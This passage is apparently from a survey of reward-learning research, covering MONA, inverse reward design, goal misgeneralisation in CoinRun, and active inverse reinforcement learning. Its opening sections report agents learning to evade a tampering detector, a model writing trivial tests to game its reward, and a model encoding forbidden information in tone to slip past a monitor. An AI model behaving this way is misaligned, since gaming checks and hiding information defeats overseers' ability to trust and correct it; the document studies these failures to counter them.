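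The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it found a way to tamper undetected, and did so in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, the approving network had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. A supervisor who recognises tampering may therefore make decoupling unnecessary, though the task may also have offered fewer opportunities to tamper. The clearest evidence for decoupling comes from 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds. The decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's score in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

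### Approval for language models

Short-sighted training stops an agent from setting up later tampering, and this half of the idea has since been applied to language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use it in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to counter what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that nobody wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

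In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for the share of them its code passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training and wrote better code, although both versions received the same feedback.

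In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as possible without that information.

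This experiment is weaker evidence about monitors than it first seems. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, but the fully short-sighted one did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some planning horizons performed well without tampering.

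MONA gives up plans that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. The paper's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. None of the three tests measures this loss, because in each the plan the overseer missed was bad. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day and advised better monitoring first.

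MONA also does not prevent tampering in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just returns the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, the incentive that decoupling was meant to remove. Making each step small enough for the overseer to judge helps, but a very capable agent may be able to do serious harm in a short step.

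The approval must also be a forecast, made without seeing what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and its result served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through its tone. At the extreme, if the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

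There are many ways to produce approval between a pure forecast and a pure outcome, and Farquhar and colleagues left open which of them best combines safety with performance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) addresses this question by reproducing the gridworld and studying learned approval.

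## Terrain not seen in training: Lavaland and CoinRun

Even honest feedback that reaches an agent intact cannot distinguish between two goals that call for the same behaviour everywhere in training, so the agent could learn either one. The difference appears only when the agent meets something new, like the glass floor, about which no supervisor had expressed a view.

### A written reward as evidence

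In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet only dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward function that favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Her function doesn't penalise lava, so when the robot meets some, it drives straight through.

Their remedy is to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. Alice settled on it because it made the robot behave well in the training world, so it says little about anything that world did not contain. For a written function w and a true reward function R,

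P(w given R) = exp(β·V(w)) / Σ exp(β·V(w′)), summed over all functions w′ that Alice could have written.

V(w) is the average true reward, as measured by R, that a robot following w would earn in the training world. This is the noisy-rationality formula again, except that the options are the reward functions Alice could write, and β measures how good she is at designing them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each R.

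Suppose each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1 point, and the training world has two routes to the target, one over five squares of dirt and the other over three of grass. At first the robot considers it equally likely that the penalty for a square of grass is 1 point or 3, and equally likely that a square of lava is worth −10 or +10. Alice could write either penalty for grass. She writes 3, and leaves lava at 0 because she never thought of it.

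A robot following Alice's function takes the dirt path, which is worth −5. If grass is worth −3, the grass path is worth −9, so with β = 1 Alice would write this function with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), about 98%. If grass is worth −1, the grass path is worth −3, and the probability falls to about 12%. The robot's belief that grass is worth −3 therefore rises from 50% to 89%. Its belief about lava stays at 50%, because the value of lava affects neither path.

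The sum is hard to compute when there are many possible functions, because each one requires working out how a robot would behave under it. One shortcut is to pretend that Alice demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst

In the test world, the direct path crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses seven squares of dirt.

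| How the robot plans | Direct path | Detour | It takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Alice's function as written | −3 | −7 | The lava |
| By the average of the possible reward functions | −3 | −7 | The lava |
| By the worst of the possible reward functions | −13 | −7 | The detour |

The second robot is uncertain about lava but crosses it anyway, because the possible rewards of −10 and +10 average to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the third way of planning, in which the robot draws a sample of reward functions from its beliefs. It scores each path by the lowest reward the path gets under any of them, and looks for the path with the highest score.

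Worst-case planning needs a reference point. If designers happen to give one of two options a reward of 0 under every reward function, a cautious robot will choose that option unless the other is better under all of them. In preliminary trials, the best reference point was the average terrain of the training world, though a different one might suit a test world less like the training world.

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar giant pot of gold. If the unfamiliar square is worth +10, the direct path earns 7 points and the detour earns 14 fewer.

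The experiments took place in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also avoided the lava when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, with one classifying lava as the target and the other classifying it as grass. The robot went instead to a target that both sensors classified correctly.

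In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. A simulated designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava about as well as before. But when the designer first used a classifier to sort squares into the three known types and then gave each type a reward, every method did much worse, because the classifier could easily label a lava square as a target.

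The candidate reward functions must also include something close to the true one. The method assumed that reward is a weighted sum of the features the robot observes. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would describe what Alice wants.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

A robot that knows it is uncertain about the reward can also ask its designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward function with a series of these questions. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, then stops. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later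 buys one.

Her finished function shows only that the nonstop flight was best. In the active method, she chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. An agent would buy a $6 overnight flight under the first and an $8 daytime flight under the second. Neither is what she wants, but choosing the second shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth at least $2 to her.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers in flight shopping and in a gridworld with hot and cold objects. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better performance in new environments than the original method, and choosing the most informative questions improved it further. Alice could also set the weight of one or two features while the system held the rest fixed.

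This does not solve the lava problem, however. The designer judges each function by the behaviour it produces in training, so if training contains no lava, no question can reveal how the designer values lava. Someone has to put lava into a question, either by imagining it, as in ReQueST, or by choosing a training environment that contains it.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the designers left nothing out of the reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and gets past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

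In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these, giving them 10 points for getting the coin, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

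This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define it as behaviour that earns low reward but is better explained by some goal than by a fixed routine. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not specify what counts as "low". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task, which excludes agents that are merely confused.

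The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

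Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. But designers can add this kind of variety only if they know which feature to vary, and in this experiment they knew only because they had created the problem deliberately.

An agent may keep pursuing the wrong goal even when the reward in the new setting contradicts it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in an order it had to discover, often with an expert partner to follow. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its past rewards and so had the information it needed to stop.

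### Why doubt helps in Lavaland but not in CoinRun

The Lavaland robot plans its path using a set of possible reward functions, some of which heavily penalize lava. The CoinRun agent doesn't use a reward function when it acts. Training used the reward to adjust a network that turns images into moves, and a network that ran right received as much reward as one that looked for the coin. The trained agent can be unsure which move to make without being unsure about its goal.

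In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first kind of doubt is enough. Their CoinRun agent handed control to an expert for one step whenever it was unsure enough of its move. This helped, but the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because more of the help came early.

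Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The helper given the game's images asked in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation of those images asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, usually near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, no measure of doubt computed from that network could depend on whether the coin is there.

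Doubt about the reward function becomes useful once the agent has the missing alternative to consider. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm that compares the training levels with images from 50 new levels, without any rewards for the new ones. It produced two reward functions that fit the training data, in effect "go to the end" and "get the coin". The table shows how often each agent got a randomly placed coin in 50,000 levels.

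| Agent | Coin collected |
|---|---|
| A script that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that pursues the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent told by a human which candidate is right | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent picks up the coin just because it is in the way. The ordinary agent did only slightly better than that, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. One human choice made a large difference, but it was possible only because the algorithm had already found the right pair of candidates. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to test elsewhere.

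Shah and colleagues suggest a general version, in which a system keeps every function that fits the training data and defers to people when the functions disagree. Besides the computation required, they see a dilemma much like the one in Lavaland. A system that requires all the functions to agree may be too cautious to be useful, and one that averages them depends heavily on its prior.

### Predicting what an agent will go for

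When several goals fit an agent's training, something else must determine which one it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from the agent's training history. They also looked at how an earlier goal affects a later one, because developers train today's most capable models in several stages.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to move through randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each agent trained for one or two stages of 3 million steps, and the goal could change between stages. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object worth no points.

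They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The test used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no goal had had in training, which makes 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair 100 times. From the results Brown and Young calculated an Elo score for every object, as chess federations do for players:

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

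"Reaching neither object" counted as another competitor. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between most of these objects in training.

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time, so shape doesn't always matter more. Earlier goals also affected what agents preferred. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new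 feature.

To explain this, Brown and Young built a small model with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape. These determine a value for each feature, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The model does not run the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters. It simulates each training stage by adjusting the hidden numbers to increase

J = p + τ·h(p), where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

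Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half. τ allows for agents that pursue their goals imperfectly. J is largest when v, the goal's value, equals 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so training pushes v towards 1.43, which gives an 81% chance of reaching the goal.

A fitted table K determines how the features share this increase. K(i, j) measures how strongly training on feature j changes the value of feature i. If the goal's value was v₀ before the stage, then without a distractor

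change in the value of feature i = (1/τ − v₀) · K(i, goal) / K(goal, goal),

where K(i, goal) adds up the entries for the goal's colour and shape, and K(goal, goal) adds those sums for both features. Applying this formula to Brown and Young's fitted numbers, with all values starting at zero, gives the following.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
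| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.60, so less is left to learn in the second stage. Red gains further value, the cross ends up with little more than a third of the value it would otherwise have had, and the diamond keeps almost all of its value even though it no longer brings any reward. The real agents showed the same effects.

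The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where zero is a perfect match.

| Predictor | Agents left out of the fitting | Two-stage agents, after fitting only on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
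| Model that uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions from the last training stage alone are much less accurate, so an agent doesn't necessarily want what it was last trained to want. The full model also worked for agents trained with distractors after Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained without them.

The full model handled the order of training poorly. When two goals shared a feature, swapping the training stages could change a real agent's preferences considerably, but the model barely improved on one that ignored order. The model is also limited because it adds up features. Its error was 0.151 when fitted to all the agents. Fitting feature values separately to each agent would still leave an error of 0.125, while using a separate value for every object would reduce it to 0.092.

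These results come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. The model also learned its table from hundreds of trained agents, and training that many large language models would be too expensive for anyone.

### Finding the levels that matter

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the failure, rather than predict it, by changing which levels the agent trains on. Ordinary training maximises the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, an agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may never correct such a small loss.

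Their alternative uses an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is greatest. An agent that runs to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average score on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary is within ε of the best average score.

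In three gridworlds, ordinary training needed between 1% and 10% of levels to distinguish the goals before the agent learned the right one. The strongest adversary succeeded with every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%. However, it used the best possible score for each level, which is not normally available. When it used estimates instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex gridworld. An adversary also cannot repeat a kind of level that it has never found or made.

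*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses agents that propose their own targets and learn to reject infeasible ones. This should stop an agent from chasing targets it cannot reach, but not from heading for the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, which is reachable.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal and goal misgeneralisation can occur together. Minimax regret addresses only misgeneralisation, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. If Alice had left lava out of the reward function, the adversary could generate any number of lava fields, and driving across them would produce no regret.

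## Learning rewards in environments whose workings are unknown

The CoinRun agent could not learn that the coin mattered, because in training the coin was always at the end of the level. Anyone who infers a reward function from a supervisor's behaviour has the same difficulty, even if the supervisor never makes a mistake, because in any one environment exactly the same behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited evidence of this kind could single out the right reward function.

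### A corridor with a movable door

Suppose a supervisor walks from the entrance of a building to their desk every morning. The only route takes six moves and passes a coffee machine. Reaching the desk is worth 10 points, and each move subtracts 1. The agent is considering two reward functions, one that gives no points for passing the machine and one that gives 3.

The supervisor walks past the machine in both cases, so watching for a thousand mornings would not settle the question. Then builders move a door, which opens a direct route of four moves and leaves the old route available.

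| Route | Machine worth 0 | Machine worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before: past the machine | 4 | 7 |
| After: direct | 6 | 6 |
| After: past the machine | 4 | 7 |

A supervisor who doesn't care about coffee now takes the direct route, and one who values it at 3 points still walks past the machine. A detour therefore shows that the supervisor values coffee at no less than the 2 points the detour loses. If the builders moved the door again so that the detour took four extra moves, and the supervisor switched to the direct route, the agent would know that the supervisor values coffee at between 2 and 4 points.

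*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of ambiguity *experimental*, because a further experiment can remove it. Ng and Russell had shown which reward functions R fit an observed policy π in a known environment. For every action a, R must satisfy

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The inequality means that the supervisor could never gain by taking action a once and then returning to their usual behaviour. Every new environment adds inequalities of this kind, and only reward functions that satisfy all of them remain.

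### What no experiment can settle

The reward function R = 0 satisfies every such inequality. If everything has zero reward, including the effort of walking, then going to the desk is as good as any other behaviour. An agent therefore cannot rule out, however long it watches, that the supervisor is indifferent to everything and just happens to act like someone who likes coffee.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also makes no difference, just like counting money in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same number to the reward for every state makes no difference either. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities *representational* and regard the last two as harmless because the reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

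Adding a constant to the reward mattered in Frye and Feige's box example, where the task ended at a goal. Amin and Singh's tasks never end, so the constant adds the same total to every policy.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can build any environment from a fixed set of states can quickly remove all the experimental ambiguity. First the learner pairs up the states and lets the supervisor choose, in each state, between staying and moving to its partner. Each round eliminates half of the remaining candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. The learner then offers a choice between staying in a state s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the supervisor is indifferent at α = 0.3, s is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The learner can search for this α for every state at once,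 halving the range of possible values with each environment. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

Nobody can rearrange a supervisor's world that freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. In the best of many attempts with a single maze, the learner's estimate for at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5 points. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27 points. With 25 random mazes, the largest error was 0.97 points at best.

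These results depend on the supervisor always behaving optimally. A supervisor who sometimes errs can reveal more about their preferences. Under noisy rationality, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so how often they take the worse route shows how much worse they find it. But the learner has to know β to infer this.

### One person, many tasks

A deployed agent usually can't choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an agent that does a long series of tasks for one person. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also has a private reward function, the same for every task, that covers things like courtesy to other drivers. An agent that knew only the task reward might park perfectly but block the neighbours' cars.

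In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy is within ε of optimal, the person accepts it. Otherwise, the proposal counts as a mistake, and the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done. The agent aims to make as few mistakes as possible.

It keeps a region of reward functions that could still be right, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts on the one at the centre. When it makes a mistake, the demonstration shows on which side of the centre the right reward function lies. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. Each mistake shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion, while reward functions very close to the right one always stay in. The region therefore can't shrink forever, and the agent can't keep making mistakes. Even if an adversary picks the tasks,

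number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of states minus one and the private reward for each state lies between −1 and 1.

In the nine-square rug room, d is 8. If ε is 0.1 points per step, the bound is 680 mistakes, which is a lot for nine squares but covers an unlimited number of tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε), so the best possible bound grows with d at a rate somewhere between d and d². If the agent may choose its own tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are.

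The known task rewards also remove some of the ambiguity that Amin and Singh had called unavoidable. If a task gives a known 2 points for taking the direct route, the supervisor's choice measures the value of coffee in those points, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. Two private reward functions then lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. To prove this, Amin and colleagues choose a task reward that cancels one of the two functions. Every policy is then equally good under the cancelled function, but under the other, some policies are better than others unless the two functions differ by a constant.

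An agent can make few mistakes without learning what the person wants. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and never find out about the coffee. Only an agent that could no longer make a mistake in *any* task is guaranteed to have the private reward function nearly right.

The bound also holds only if the person demonstrates perfectly and can tell whether a proposed policy is more than ε worse than the best. In a more realistic version, the agent acts, and the person checks each action and takes over from the state where the agent went wrong, because starting again from the beginning might never lead back to that state. Single demonstrations are noisier evidence than complete policies, so the agent collects a batch of them before it updates, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

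"Unknown environment" here means a new one. The agent is told how each new task works, and all the tasks share the same states and actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a task with a glass floor or with the lava that Alice forgot.

### Exploring to interpret advice

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can't interpret even perfect advice. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent at a crossing of four paths. An expert recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure, and the agent can't tell whether the expert prefers carrots or the treasure is very hard to reach.

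Suppose the carrot path always succeeds and the treasure path succeeds with probability p. The advice then implies that the treasure is worth at most 1/p carrots, which is ten carrots if p is 0.1 but only about 1.1 if p is 0.9. The agent has to try the treasure path to learn p.

In general, a reward function fits the expert if it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ P(s′ given s and a) · V(s′) − penalty(s, a).

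V is the value of being in a state, and the sum is over the states s′ that might come next. The penalty is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. Because the formula contains P, an error about how the environment works leads to an error about the reward.

Earlier methods with guarantees let the agent test any action in any state on request. The algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, AceIRL, has to walk there. In every state it visits, it sees what the expert would do. It works in rounds:

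1. It estimates P and the expert's policy from what it has seen so far.
2. For each action in each state, it calculates how wrong the reward could still be. This uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits.
3. It adds up the uncertainty along possible routes, which limits how much worse than the best policy its own could be. It counts only policies that might still turn out to be optimal, since errors about hopeless routes do no harm.
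4. It finds the exploration policy that should reduce this limit most in the next round, and follows it for a fixed number of runs.
5. It updates its estimates, and stops when the limit is at most a quarter of the target error ε.

With high probability, every reward function that truly fits the expert then has a counterpart among those the agent has recovered, and the other way round, with a loss of at most ε from using one for the other. Ignoring logarithms, this takes at most on the order of

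H⁵ · R² · S · A / ε²

samples, where H is the number of steps in a run, R the largest possible reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the error quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of a run multiplies it by 32. A second bound is lower when the best action is clearly better than the runner-up. In the worst case, having to walk costs no more than being able to test any state on request, at least as far as these bounds can show.

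The experiments, which used a simulated expert, gave less favorable results on this point. The table shows the average number of samples needed to find a policy that loses less than 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies.

| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple version | AceIRL, full version | Testing any state on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
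| Double chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Chain | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Random environments | 22 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Small gridworld | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |

The simple version explores wherever uncertainty is currently greatest, without predicting how much a visit would reduce it. Full AceIRL clearly beats random exploration where interesting places are far away, but has no advantage in the small gridworld. Full AceIRL also has to revise its plan often. When it explored the four paths for 200 runs at a time instead of 50, it needed 16,160 samples, not many fewer than random exploration needed.

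AceIRL works only with a finite number of states and solves an optimisation problem in every round. It tries to limit the number of samples but ignores any damage done while collecting them, so it would walk off a cliff if doing so looked informative. It also explores a single environment, so it recovers the set of reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour there but can't identify which of them would still be right if the environment changed, for example if a door were moved.

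### Designing the scene to ask about

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method in which an agent asks a person to compare routes and invents both the routes and the environment they run through. CRED assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and type of terrain, and keeps a belief about the weights.

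For each question, CRED draws many possible sets of preference weights from this belief and keeps the ones that differ most from one another. It works out the best route under each set, then picks the pair of routes whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. An outer search repeats this in different imagined environments and keeps the one that yields the most informative pair.

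In the corridor, the agent's two reward functions lead to the same route before the builders move the door, so there is nothing to compare. Afterwards they lead to different routes. With β = 1, a supervisor who values the machine at 3 points has a 73% chance of picking the route past it, and one who doesn't care about the machine has a 12% chance. If the agent initially thought both reward functions equally likely, the supervisor's choice gives it an average of 0.3 bits of information, out of the 1 bit it needs to identify the right one.

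Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users. In a 15-by-15 gridworld, a robot crossed brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learned from questions based on one map and then found routes on three others. Routes chosen with CRED's learned weights earned 0.7% less reward than the best possible on average, while the best competing method, which compares random routes, earned 4.4% less. Neither half of CRED by itself did better than comparing random routes, so the gain came from combining them.

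In the second test, the robot learned on an invented network of 9 junctions and 12 streets, then planned deliveries on a real street map with much longer distances. CRED lost 0.01% and random routes lost 0.33%, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was little room for improvement because the robot chose the right street about 90% of the time before asking any questions.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept a street task but replaced the gridworld with a lunar landing game and a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. They also recruited 25 people, who answered six questions per task. With CRED, the median correlation between the learned and the true reward was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the streets, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random routes in random environments. The difference for the table was not significant. In the simulated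 street task, random routes in random environments did at least as well as CRED, but people found these routes harder to compare, partly because the routes didn't always reach the destination.

The participants were told what to prefer, for instance to keep the coffee away from electronics, so the study measured how well CRED recovers a stated preference. CRED is also slow because it solves a planning problem for every set of weights in every environment it generates. As with the ellipsoid method, its queries can only cover features that someone has already listed.

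### What is worth knowing

Some information about a reward function doesn't affect what an agent should do. Once the agent knows that lava is worse than any detour, for example, it doesn't need to know how much worse. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start each demonstration where it should reveal the most about the agent's mistakes. For every state and action, their method tracks the probability that the action would be better than the agent's current choice by more than a tolerable amount.

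This avoids a failure of an earlier method, which requested demonstrations wherever the expert's next action was hardest to predict. One gridworld contained a jail with no exit, where every action was equally pointless. The expert acted at random there, so its actions never became easier to predict. The earlier method therefore requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing.

Bajgar and colleagues give the first guarantee of this kind for an expert who makes mistakes, assuming that the agent knows β and how the environment works. The guarantee is very loose. For 100 squares, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of the best policy, its upper limit is more than a trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a variant of the method that gives more weight to squares the agent expects to visit needed only about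 50 single actions by the expert to meet the same standard. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, an older method that looks for the largest plausible loss did about as well.

Informative questions may be unpleasant to answer. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that a system which asks questions only to reduce its uncertainty keeps showing people behaviour it is unsure about, so they see little progress even while its estimate of their preferences improves.

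### Training a new agent on an old reward

If a system has learned what someone wants, its reward function should be able to train another agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by learning reward functions from simulated comparisons, much as the 2017 Atari system did. They then froze the reward functions and used them to train new agents from scratch.

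In one test, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah had to run. The longer the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. Longer training had filled the comparisons with clips of good running, so the reward function was trained on few examples of the clumsy movements every new agent starts with, and its rewards for them were probably unreliable.

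In another test, an agent earned points for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and the reward function sometimes wrongly assigned high rewards there. Some of the new agents pursued these false rewards and scored almost nothing, though about as many did better than the originals. Averaging five reward functions removed the failures, because the five rarely made the same error in the same place. The original agents performed equally well with or without the averaging, so their performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

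The tasks were small and had simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work on larger ones. Longer training did no comparable harm in their simplest environments. But the result undermines a common kind of evidence, because an agent's good behavior alongside its reward function shows only that the two work together while new comparisons keep correcting both.

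A learned reward can also fail because it depends on the layout of the building where it was learned. Suppose an agent watches the supervisor walk east to their desk and concludes that every step east is worth 1 point. This reward fits the original layout perfectly, but if the desk moves to the west end, the agent will still walk east. The terms in V and P in Lindner and colleagues' formula allow such rewards, which are right for one P and wrong for another. Making the reward depend only on states rules out points for walking east, but it doesn't determine the value of the coffee machine.

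The theory of when a learned reward transfers is clearest in two cases: when the agent must work in every environment with the same states, and when it must work in only one new environment and knows which. To be exactly right in the first case, the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a constant, and also by scale if no task reward fixes the units. If it is instead within ε of the true reward in every state, the error in any policy's average reward is at most ε, so the policy with the highest average learned reward is at most 2ε worse than the best policy in any of these environments. The second case places much weaker requirements on the learned reward. Metelli and colleagues studied it in 2021, and AceIRL builds on their analysis.

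### The supervisor as a fixed instrument

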